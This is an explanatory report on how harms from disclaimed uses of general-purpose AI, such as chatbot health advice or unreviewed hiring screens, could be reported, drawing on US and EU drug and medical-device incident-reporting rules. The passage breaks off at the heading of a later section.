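# Who should report harms when general-purpose AI fails in a use its developer disclaimed

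## What a disclaimed use is and who can see the harm

General-purpose AI models and systems can do many different tasks. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The organisation that builds a model, its developer, also sets its terms of use, which commonly exclude or warn against medical, legal, hiring and other sensitive uses. A disclaimed use is one that the developer excludes or warns against. People and businesses still use the systems for disclaimed uses, and some of them, or the people they deal with, are harmed.

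An incident report is an account of such a harm, sent to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a public database or the company that made the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and defines an incident as any event that caused harm or could have. Drug makers, hospitals and airlines have filed reports like these for decades. For general-purpose AI the rules are new and patchy, and a disclaimer complicates them further, because the company that knows the model best has said in advance that it does not take responsibility for the use. The duty to report could fall on that developer, on the deployer (a business, public body or professional that uses the system on its own patients, customers, applicants or staff), or on the end user, the private person typing into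 a chatbot.

### From the developer to the person harmed

To recognise that an AI system contributed to a harm, someone has to connect what the model produced, what a person or business then decided, and what injury or loss followed. A single party rarely has all of this information.

A developer that runs its own chatbot holds the conversation logs and can check them for misuse. Google combines automated systems with human review to do this, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and Anthropic has a Safeguards Team that monitors for breaches of its *Usage Policy*. But both companies are looking for people who break the rules, and a user who describes chest pain and asks whether to worry is hardly doing that. The logs also end when the conversation does. A developer can find out that its model recommended rest and fluids, but not that the user was in intensive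 care two days later, unless the user returns and mentions it.

Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. The developer handles the text but sees even less of the setting. If a business uses the model to rank CVs, for example, the developer handles the CVs and the ranking, but the record of who got an interview is in the deployer's files. Sometimes the business gets access to the model through a cloud company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses only software to scan for abuse of the inputs and outputs on one of its hosting services, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. In its general policy for AI services, AWS reserves the right to ask customers what they intend to use the models for, and makes those customers and their end users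 responsible for any decisions made or advice given.

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, does not see how people use it. Meta has released its Llama models this way and relies on other people to report violations. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* ends with an e-mail address for doing so.

The deployer knows what it decided and about whom, but not how the same model behaved for its competitors, and it may never learn what happened to the person. That person knows the result but often little else. An applicant rejected by a screening tool never used it and may not know that it exists. A hospital doctor treats the illness and learns about the chatbot only if the patient mentions it. Liu and Liu, in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (2026), describe a similar problem with consumer health chatbots,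 where responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and health care institutions and is hard to assign to any of them.

Other industries handle scattered knowledge by collecting reports from several sources. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which health care staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. They also cite reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff filed only 7% of the reports in the US regulator's database, but they added information to another 7% that someone else had filed.

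### The forms a disclaimer takes

Developers disclaim uses in several places, and the wording differs more than the word "disclaimer" suggests.

The most visible form of disclaimer is a ban in a usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and medicine without human review. They also forbid building tools that give others tailored advice of the kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional takes an appropriate part. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access. Competitors' bans are also conditional. Google prohibits automated decisions that damage people's rights in employment or health care when no human supervises them. Anthropic allows customers to screen job candidates or give medical advice with its models, provided that a qualified person reviews the output first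 and the individual learns that AI produced it. A permitted hiring tool can therefore become a forbidden one if the recruiter stops checking its choices.

A contract term, by contrast, addresses the individual customer. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover private users outside Europe, the user agrees not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice" and not to use output about a person for employment, medical or similar decisions about them. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or a year's payments for the service. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission.

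Open-weight developers put their exclusions in the licence. The licence for Google's downloadable health models, *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), rules out any use that could lead a health regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. The terms therefore forbid clinical use only if it would make Google answerable for it. Distributors must seek any necessary authorisation themselves and pass the restrictions on to all later recipients.

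On-screen notices are the only disclaimers many people will read. Anthropic requires every business that runs a consumer-facing chatbot on its models to disclose, at the start of each session or in the interface, that the user is talking to an AI. The notice does not have to mention any limits on use, medical or otherwise. Developers also list out-of-scope uses in model cards, which are documents that describe a model, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards are not binding.

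Outsiders can't easily tell how seriously developers enforce these terms. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed the policies of ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The terms also change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* applied the company's extra safeguards for hiring, legal and financial uses only where consumers would see the output, not to dealings between businesses. The current version, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, covers anyone who uses the models to screen or reject candidates.

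A disclaimer also doesn't necessarily change what the product does. When OpenAI reissued its usage policies in October 2025, many users noticed the ban on unlicensed tailored advice and concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, replied that this was not a new change to the terms and that "Model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the revision as an attempt to limit liability for answers ChatGPT would keep giving. The EU AI Act has its own rules on whether such wording also relieves a developer of legal duties.

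### How common disclaimed uses are

The fullest figures concern health, and they come from OpenAI. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) cites company data showing that more than 40 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health information every day, and that health accounts for more than 5% of all messages. eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* puts weekly use at about a quarter of 800 million users, and Liu and Liu cite an OpenAI figure of more than 230 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of these conversations happen outside clinic hours, which suggests that many people ask when no doctor is available.

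Not all of this is disclaimed use. Nearly two million of the weekly messages are about health insurance, and developers don't object to AI explaining what a diagnosis means. But in a December 2025 OpenAI survey reported by Healthcare Dive, 55% said they had used AI to check or explore symptoms, which is much closer to disclaimed use. The survey also found that three in five US adults had used AI for health questions in the previous three months. Axios describes the survey behind OpenAI's report as one of ChatGPT users, so if this is the same survey, that share is probably too high for adults in general. If only one in ten of the daily health users asks for something the terms warn against, that is still four million people a day.

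OpenAI's report calls ChatGPT an "important ally" for patients, and The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* notes that the company marketed its GPT-5 model as particularly capable in health. But ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI stressed that general chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for health care.

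Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared from AI models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025. They used 500 medical questions that people put to search engines and symptom checkers, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images. In early 2025 they sent each item three times, through the API, to every model that could process it. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so "ask your doctor" did not count.

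The share of answers to written questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, never gave one. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which disclaimed 80.7% of its mental health answers and 0.3% of those on medication. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, accounts for most of the 2024 average. For images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure does not fit their own breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images, so a plain average over the four 2025 models is roughly 10%.

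The test also used the API, whereas patients mostly use an app, so it would have missed any notice the app displays around the answer. Even so, someone who asked a 2025 model about a symptom very likely got no warning in the answer itself. The disclaimer was in the terms they accepted when they opened the account, and someone who does not know a use is disclaimed will not think of the outcome as something to report.

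### Three cases

Three invented cases cover the main ways in which a disclaimed use can go wrong.

**Case A.** An adult describes symptoms to a consumer chatbot. The model falsely reassures them, and they stay at home and end up in hospital. Here the developer has warned against the use more than banned it. OpenAI's current ban applies to people who build advice tools for others, not to a person asking about their own body. The contract term against using output for medical decisions about a person might cover the adult, though it seems to be written for decisions that someone else makes about them.

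**Case B.** A recruitment firm builds a screening tool on a general model through the API. The developer's usage policy forbids automated hiring decisions without human review, but nobody at the firm reviews the rejections, and the tool turns down applicants based on their ethnicity. This is the clearest breach of the three cases. Human review would have met the developer's condition, but the discrimination would still have been unlawful and against most usage policies.

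**Case C.** A company runs a counselling app on an open-weight model whose licence excludes medical use, and a user comes to harm. Whether counselling is medical use is debatable. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, the Korean company SK Telecom's advice on one such licence, places a student counselling chatbot at the boundary and calls for expert review. Meta released its newest open-weight model under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026), a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. The same app on that model could harm the same user without breaching the licence.

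| | Who holds the model's output | Who knows the decision | Who sees the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | Developer and end user | End user | End user, family, hospital |
| **Case B** | Recruitment firm; developer, for text that passed through its API | Recruitment firm; each applicant, for their own rejection | Nobody, until someone compares rejection rates across ethnic groups |
| **Case C** | App company and end user; developer has nothing | End user | End user, family, clinicians; app company only if someone tells it |

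Case B differs from the others in the last column because a rejected applicant cannot tell discrimination from an ordinary rejection. The harm appears as a pattern across applicants, and only the firm has the records needed to see it.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and help hold somebody responsible for them, because the two aims tend to require opposite rules. Companies will stop volunteering their mistakes if a regulator fines them for what they disclose, but punishing them requires compulsory reports, names and investigators. They suggest that governments may have to run separate systems, such as a voluntary exchange among companies modelled on aviation and a channel for citizens' complaints that can lead to an audit.

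Disclaimers make the conflict worse. Reports about forbidden uses are among the most valuable for learning, since a developer that has excluded a use has less reason to test for it. But the recruitment firm in Case B cannot report to the developer without admitting a breach, and OpenAI reserves the right to cut off customers for such breaches. The app company in Case C may be worse placed. If its model came under Google's health licence, it would have agreed to cover Google's costs from any regulatory proceeding arising from its use, so it could end up paying those costs after a candid report to a regulator. The patient in Case A risks nothing by reporting, but would first have to suspect the chatbot and then find somewhere to send the report.

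## Drug safety reporting, which covers use outside the label

A patient who suspects that a medicine caused harm has somewhere to report it, unlike the adult in Case A. Governments began collecting these reports in the 1960s, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people at most, so rarer harms tend to appear only once a drug is on sale.

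Every approved drug has a label, an official document that sets out the approved uses and doses and lists the known side effects. Doctors also prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for a purpose, patient or dose that the label does not cover. This is legal and common, although manufacturers generally may not promote it. Off-label use does not excuse a drug company from reporting harm, even if the company could argue in a lawsuit, as an AI developer might, that it should not have to answer for a use it never recommended.

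### One report, from patient to regulator

Suppose a doctor prescribes a low dose of an antipsychotic to help a patient sleep, a use for which the drug is not approved. A week later the patient collapses with an abnormal heart rhythm and spends two nights in hospital.

In the United States, the first report of harm from an ordinary prescription drug is voluntary for both the patient and the doctor. Either may call the manufacturer or report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, through its MedWatch programme, which has separate forms for health professionals and consumers. Some reporting is mandatory for other products: doctors must report certain reactions to vaccines, and hospitals have duties for medical devices.

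The manufacturer has no such choice under section 314.80 of title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). It must promptly review every adverse event it learns of, from any source. An adverse event is any harm that follows use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The company must report an event to the FDA within 15 calendar days if it is serious and not already listed on the label. Serious events include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects, so two nights in hospital would qualify. If the doctor calls on 1 June, the report is due by 16 June.

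The company's report describes the patient (age, sex, weight and medical history), the event and the drug, including its dose, dates, lot number and the diagnosis for which the doctor prescribed it. It also lists the patient's other medicines and notes whether the problem eased when the patient stopped the drug and came back when they restarted it, two of the better clues to whether the drug caused it. The company must then investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new it learns. If it cannot find out more, it keeps a record of its attempts.

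Packers and distributors named on the label have the same 15-day reporting duty. To avoid duplicates, they may instead send their reports of serious events to the company that holds the approval, but they must do so within five days and keep a copy and the date. This gives two companies that each have part of the information a fixed way to combine it, with a deadline for each.

In the European Union, the patient and the doctor may report to the national medicines authority, and *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) allows each country to require its doctors and pharmacists to report. The company must send every serious suspected reaction, from anywhere in the world, to the shared EudraVigilance database within 15 days of learning of it, and every non-serious suspected reaction inside the Union within 90 days. The company cannot refuse to consider a report because a patient sent it. National authorities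 must forward the reports they receive within the same deadlines, so the collapse should reach the database by either route.

### What the label changes

The US definition of an adverse drug experience begins with "any adverse event associated with the use of a drug in humans". It then lists professional practice, accidental and intentional overdose, abuse, withdrawal, and the failure of a drug to have its expected effect. Off-label use is not on the list, but the opening phrase plainly includes it. A patient who takes an antipsychotic to sleep is using the drug, and it would be odd if the rule covered a deliberate overdose but not a doctor's prescription. Because the report gives the dose and the diagnosis, the FDA can see that the use was off-label.

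The label's list of side effects affects the reporting deadline, but its list of approved uses does not. If an event is serious and missing from the list of side effects, the company has 15 days to report it. All other events go into a periodic report, which the company files every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. A listed side effect counts as unlisted if the patient's case is worse or more specific than the label describes. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the 15-day deadline applies.

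For some sources, however, a company does not have to report a side effect that the label already lists. The periodic reports do not have to cover events from abroad, from studies or from the scientific literature, so a listed side effect in a patient in France need not reach the FDA under this rule. For an event in a study, the company must file a 15-day report only if it also concludes that the drug may reasonably have been the cause. These exceptions depend on where the information came from and which side effects the label lists, not on what the doctor prescribed the drug for.

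Some older prescription drugs are on the US market without an approved application, and so without approved uses in the ordinary sense. The eCFR's *Records and reports concerning adverse drug experiences on marketed prescription drugs* requires their manufacturers, packers and distributors to report serious, unexpected adverse events too, so the duty to report comes with selling the drug.

### How the European Union widened its definition

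Before a reform in 2010, EU law defined an adverse reaction more narrowly, as a harmful, unintended response that occurred at doses normally used in people. Read literally, that definition excluded overdoses, and it was arguable whether it covered misuse and abuse. The rules on prompt reporting also centred on serious reactions that health professionals had reported to the company.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/84/EU* removed the reference to normal doses from the definition of an adverse reaction, which is now a response to a medicine that is "noxious and unintended". According to the preamble, the change was meant to cover medication errors, misuse, abuse and other uses outside the marketing authorisation, the EU's term for a drug's approval. The main text also requires national monitoring systems to collect information on harm from such uses. Patients' reports now count alongside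 those of doctors.

One passage in the preamble is broader, listing "reporting any use" outside the authorisation among a company's responsibilities without mentioning harm. But the 15-day and 90-day deadlines apply only to suspected reactions, so a prescription for insomnia that does the patient no harm does not trigger them.

The US rule covers an event whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, while the EU rule requires a suspicion that it did, which the preamble defines as at least a reasonable possibility of a causal link. The difference is small for reports that patients and doctors volunteer. EUPATI's *Adverse Event (AE) versus Adverse Reaction (adverse drug reaction ADR)*, a training page for patients, states that such a report counts as a suspicion unless the person who made it specifically rules out a link.

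A new directive will replace the 2001 one. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The European Commission's original proposal left the reporting rules largely unchanged but gave the reporting of off-label safety data a firmer legal basis, according to Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting*.

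### A report is not an admission

A company rarely knows within fifteen days of a patient's collapse whether its drug caused it, so the US rule ends with a no-admission clause. Under this clause, a report does not necessarily mean that the company or the FDA has concluded that the drug caused or contributed to the harm, and the company may deny that its report is an admission that it did. The clause also protects packers and distributors who report.

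This protection is limited, since the clause does not prevent the patient from suing or the FDA from acting on the report. It also does not mention doctors, whose main protection is that the FDA does not release the names of patients, health professionals or hospitals to the public. The arrangement probably works because it combines the clause with penalties for failing to report. If a company fails to keep records or file reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval, and EU countries must have penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

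An AI law could copy the clause in one sentence, but that would do little for the recruitment firm in Case B. The clause deals with causation, and by reporting, the firm would still be admitting that it breached the developer's terms. A drug company does not face this problem, because reporting an off-label prescription reveals nothing improper about its own conduct and usually nothing improper about the doctor's.

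### How regulators find a signal

A single report seldom proves that a drug caused a reaction, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators look for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a drug may cause a particular reaction. One common screening tool, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of reports on one drug that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs.

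| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This drug** | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| **All other drugs** | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

The reaction makes up 10% of the reports on this drug and 1% of the reports on the others, so its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*, suggested treating a drug and reaction combination as a signal if it has at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. It is above 100 here, so the example easily meets all three criteria.

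The table contains only counts of reports, not of people who took the drug, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction ten times as likely. The PRR would be the same whether 10,000 people or two million took it. If all 20 reports are genuine, at least 0.2% of those people had the reaction in the first case, but the share could be as low as 0.001% in the second.

Changes in reporting behaviour can also move the ratio. If a newspaper article triples the reports of this reaction for this drug, a rises from 20 to 60, the drug's share becomes 60/240, or 25%, and the PRR rises to 25 although no more patients have been harmed. The ratio changes little if people under-report all reactions equally. If half of this drug's reports are never submitted, a is 10 and b is 90, and the PRR is still 10. It is misleading when people under-report some reactions more than others, which they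 often do. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate with better data, and perhaps to change the label or restrict the drug.

In the United States, the reports behind these calculations moved on 11 March 2026 to the FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. AEMS replaces FAERS, the long-standing database for drugs, along with the databases for vaccines and for animal drugs and foods. The FDA planned to add reports on medical devices and human foods in May. Its page of possible new risks, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, now draws on AEMS, but the reports still depend on someone noticing a harm and deciding to mention it.

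### How many reactions go unreported

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many reactions had occurred, for example by monitoring patients closely, and compared that number with the reports that reached the authorities or the manufacturer. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

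The studies varied in method and setting, and many date from before patients could easily report online, so 94% should not be treated as a constant. But the figure shows how much of the drug system depends on its first step, which is optional. At that rate, the 20 reports in the PRR example would represent about 330 reactions. The company's 15-day duty is strict and backed by penalties, but it begins only once the company hears of the event.

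Later research has looked more at why health professionals don't report harms. García-Abeijon, Costa, Taracido and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies. More than four in five found that professionals believed only severe reactions need reporting, and a similar share identified what the review calls lethargy, meaning procrastination and lack of interest. Neither reason has much to do with liability, so a no-admission clause would not remove them, though simpler forms and better training might.

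### How much harm off-label use does

Report databases cannot show whether off-label use is more dangerous, since nobody knows how many patients take a drug off-label. Eguale and colleagues, in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), could measure the risk because they had unusual records from primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors used an electronic system to record why they prescribed each drug and how the treatment turned out. The study covered 46,021 adults and 151,305 new prescriptions from 2005 to 2009, about 12% of them off-label.

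There were 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 for on-label treatment. After adjustment for differences between the patients and drugs, the risk was 44% higher off-label (95% confidence interval 34% to 55%). The risk was 54% higher when the off-label use lacked strong scientific evidence, as about four in five off-label prescriptions did. When strong evidence supported the use, the risk was not clearly higher (10% higher, with an interval from 12% lower to 38% higher).

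This was an observational study, and patients who receive a drug off-label may differ from others in ways the records don't show. A doctor might try an unproven treatment because the patient is sicker or because the standard drugs have failed. The result still suggests that whether a use has been tested matters more than whether it is on the label. Regulators therefore have a good reason to want reports about off-label use in particular, because these reports concern the patients about whom the least is known.

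### Where the comparison with AI fails

A patient harmed by off-label use of a drug usually has a prescriber, a named product and a record of the dose, but someone harmed by a disclaimed use of AI may have none of these.

The prescriber matters most in Case A. A doctor who prescribed a drug knows what the patient took, and hospital staff routinely ask new patients about their medicines but not about chatbots. Nonprescription drugs also reach people without a prescriber. FDA's *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014) refers to a 2006 US law on reporting serious adverse events for these products. The law requires the company named on the package to report the serious events it is told about, and to print an address or telephone number where people can reach it. A chatbot could display a reporting link just as easily, but the person would still have to suspect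 that the chatbot had caused the harm.

Someone who took a tablet can read its name off the box, and EU countries must try to trace reactions to biological medicines, such as vaccines, to a particular batch. In Case C, a user of the counselling app may know only the app's name and not which model it runs on. If ten apps run on the same open-weight model and each produces two reports of the same harm, no single app reaches the three cases that Evans and colleagues suggested as a minimum. The 20 reports would amount to a signal only if someone knew that the apps shared a model. Developers also update models, sometimes under an unchanged name, so reports from spring and autumn may concern different systems.

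A saved chatbot conversation records use in far more detail than a drug's dose and date. But a chatbot may give different answers to two people who describe the same chest pain, whereas the same tablet at the same dose contains the same substance. Doctors can also stop a drug and see whether the patient recovers, which helps show whether the drug caused the harm. They can't do the equivalent in Case A, because the patient acted on the chatbot's answer days ago. The closest equivalent in the US drug rule is its inclusion of drugs that fail to work, where the harm comes from an untreated illness.

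Case B has no equivalent in these rules. The drug system can find a pattern across thousands of patients only because each patient or their doctor noticed that something was wrong. Rejected applicants usually have no way to notice this, so regulators would have no reports from which to calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

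## Medical device reporting, where hospitals share the duty

In the United States, the legal duty to report harm from an ordinary drug starts with the manufacturer, and the hospital that treated the patient doesn't have to report it. For medical devices, which range from infusion pumps and implants to software that reads scans, the hospital has a duty too. According to the FDA, manufacturers and importers have had to report since December 1984, and Congress added hospitals and similar institutions in 1990. A hospital uses someone else's product on its own patients, much as a deployer uses an AI model that someone else built, so the hospital's duty is the closest precedent for requiring deployers to report.

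### Who must report in the United States

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) gives each party a different duty.

| Who | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer** | Deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to; malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection or the FDA has asked |
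| **Importer** | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| **Importer** | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| **Hospital** | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| **Hospital** | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| **Hospital** | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
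| **Distributor** | Nothing, but it must keep records of complaints | – | – |
| **Doctor's office, patient** | Whatever they choose | FDA | None |

The importer's 30-day deadline still applied in July 2026, according to eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The hospital's duty also applies to nursing homes, ambulance services, home care groups and outpatient centres for surgery, diagnosis or treatment, which, like hospitals, are legally "user facilities". Doctors' offices are exempt, even when several doctors share a practice. So is a licensed practitioner who makes a device solely for their own patients. A doctor who built a diagnostic assistant on a general-purpose model for their own practice might therefore have no duty to report harms, even if the assistant counted as a device.

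A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A two-night hospital stay, which is enough under the drug rule, does not qualify by itself.

The hospital's deadline starts when a member of its medical staff learns of the event. The hospital has to report only what it reasonably knows and does not have to investigate further. The manufacturer must investigate the cause of every event, ask the hospital for any missing information, and explain in its own report any gaps that remain. This division of work is sensible because the hospital knows what happened to the patient and the manufacturer knows the product.

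The no-admission clause protects the hospital and its employees as well as the manufacturer. The FDA may reveal which hospital made a report only in enforcement cases, or to the manufacturer, certain officials and congressional committees. Copying this confidentiality rule would not help the recruitment firm in Case B, because the firm's report would go to the developer whose terms it had broken.

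Two smaller provisions would also suit AI. Distributors must keep complaint records that the FDA can inspect. Like a cloud company offering a model, they pass a product along without using it. A manufacturer that receives a report about a device it did not make must forward it to the FDA with a letter explaining the mistake. This rule would suit Case C, where a user of the counselling app could easily complain to the wrong company.

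### User error and off-label use

Under the US rule, a device has "caused or contributed" to a harm if it was or may have been a factor. The definition lists user error among the possible causes, alongside design, manufacture and labelling. A hospital therefore cannot skip a report just because a nurse entered the wrong dose.

Off-label use is not on the list, but the definition is broad enough to include it. If a surgeon uses a device for an operation outside its label and the patient dies, the device may have been a factor, so both the hospital and the manufacturer must report the death.

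The test for a malfunction is narrower. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or to perform as intended, judged by the use for which the company labels or markets it. A device that fails in an off-label use without harming anyone has therefore arguably not malfunctioned. The label makes little difference to the duty to report once someone has died or suffered a serious injury, but it can remove the duty to report a near miss.

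### Why the European Union leaves out abnormal use

In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents with their devices. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), guidance endorsed by the MDCG, a group of national representatives, treats a hospital's account as a complaint for the manufacturer to assess. The manufacturer has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. If it is unsure whether it has to report, it must report anyway.

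The list of serious harms is wider than the American one. It includes any condition that requires a hospital stay, and impairments that lead to diagnosed psychological trauma. It also covers indirect harm, such as misdiagnosis or delayed treatment, where information from a device leads someone to make a wrong decision or no decision. The harm in Cases A and C would be of this indirect kind, although whether a general chatbot is a device is a separate question.

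But a harm counts only if it follows from an "incident", which must involve a problem with the product. This can be a malfunction or deterioration, a side effect, inadequate instructions, or a use error caused by the device's ergonomic features, such as its displays, alarms and menus. If a nurse misreads a confusing menu, that is an incident and must be reported if the outcome is serious, whereas forgetting a step is not an incident.

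MDCG distinguishes use errors from abnormal use, which it defines as a deliberate violation of the intended use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through interface design. Its example is a doctor's medical decision to use a device for a condition that the instructions do not cover. The manufacturer must document such a case and handle it within its own quality system, but does not have to report it. EU law has explicitly covered harm from off-label use of drugs since the 2010 reform, so the regulator may learn that an off-label prescription injured a patient but not that an off-label device did.

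The exclusion is based on the limits of the manufacturer's control. An international standard on the usability of medical devices defines abnormal use, and its examples include sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute, which explains these standards to manufacturers, finds it unclear why the definition refers to the manufacturer's control. It suggests that the user, or the organisation that bought the device, may be ultimately responsible for how people use it. If reports exist to reveal faults that a manufacturer can correct, a doctor's considered decision to depart from the instructions is not such a fault.

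This argument has a weakness, because the manufacturer is supposed to plan for that decision. A separate standard on risk management requires it to document reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. The Johner Institute classes off-label use as both abnormal and reasonably foreseeable. The EU's device law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings, which would include disclaimers. So a company has to foresee an off-label use and design against it, but may not have to tell a regulator when that use injures someone.

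MDCG does expect manufacturers to learn from abnormal use. If records show that many doctors are departing from the instructions in the same way, the company can reconsider the intended purpose or take corrective action. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) reports that the current guidance still distinguishes abnormal use from use error, and advises companies to consider the design and whether the use was foreseeable before closing a case as "user error". The European Commission (2025) has proposed amending the device regulation and the list of product laws in the AI Act.

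An AI law that copied the exclusion would produce an odd result in Case B. The discrimination would be reportable if the recruitment firm dropped human review because the tool's settings were confusing, but nobody would have to report it if the firm dropped review on purpose to save money.

### A missed cancer

Suppose the FDA has cleared a company to sell an AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The label excludes women with breast implants. Using it on them would be off-label, since Team-NB's *Off-Label Use* (2022), a position paper from the bodies that certify devices in the EU, lists use outside the specified population as an example. A hospital runs the tool on every mammogram anyway. The tool marks nothing on the scan of a woman with implants, and the radiologist sees nothing either. A year later she has an advanced tumour, and a doctor at the same hospital finds it on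 the old scan.

In the United States the doctor has no personal duty to report, but the hospital must report if the delay made the cancer life-threatening and the tool may have been a factor. The hospital can decide against reporting if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as one of its own doctors or risk managers, reasonably concludes that the tool did not contribute. It must keep the information behind this conclusion on file. A radiologist could plausibly argue that they would have missed the tumour without the tool.

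If the hospital reports the injury, and its staff made the connection on Monday 1 June 2026, the manufacturer must have the report by 15 June. The manufacturer then has until 15 July to inform the FDA. Otherwise, the FDA would see the case in the hospital's annual summary, due by 1 January. If the woman had died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA directly by 15 June. The exclusion on the label does not release the hospital or the manufacturer from reporting her injury.

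The woman may report to the FDA herself, but only if she knows that software looked at her scan.

Suppose instead that a second radiologist spots the tumour the next day. The hospital doesn't have to report, because there is no serious injury and hospitals never have to report malfunctions. The manufacturer can argue that the tool did not malfunction, because the label made no claim about women with implants. Nobody has to report, although the same thing could happen to the next patient.

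In the EU, whether the manufacturer must report depends on why the hospital used the tool on this patient. If the radiologist knew about the exclusion and used the tool anyway, the example in the 2023 guidance points to abnormal use, which the manufacturer documents but does not report. If the software accepted the scan without a warning, or the instructions made the exclusion hard to find, the event could be a use error linked to the design or a case of inadequate information. A manufacturer that heard about it on 15 June would then have until 30 June to report, or until 25 June if its risk analysis had not considered this kind of harm.

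In this example the hospital sent every scan to the tool automatically, so it is hard to say that anyone deliberately violated the intended use. But the manufacturer assesses whether anyone did, and it has to rely on the hospital to say what the radiologist knew.

### Late reports and missing ones

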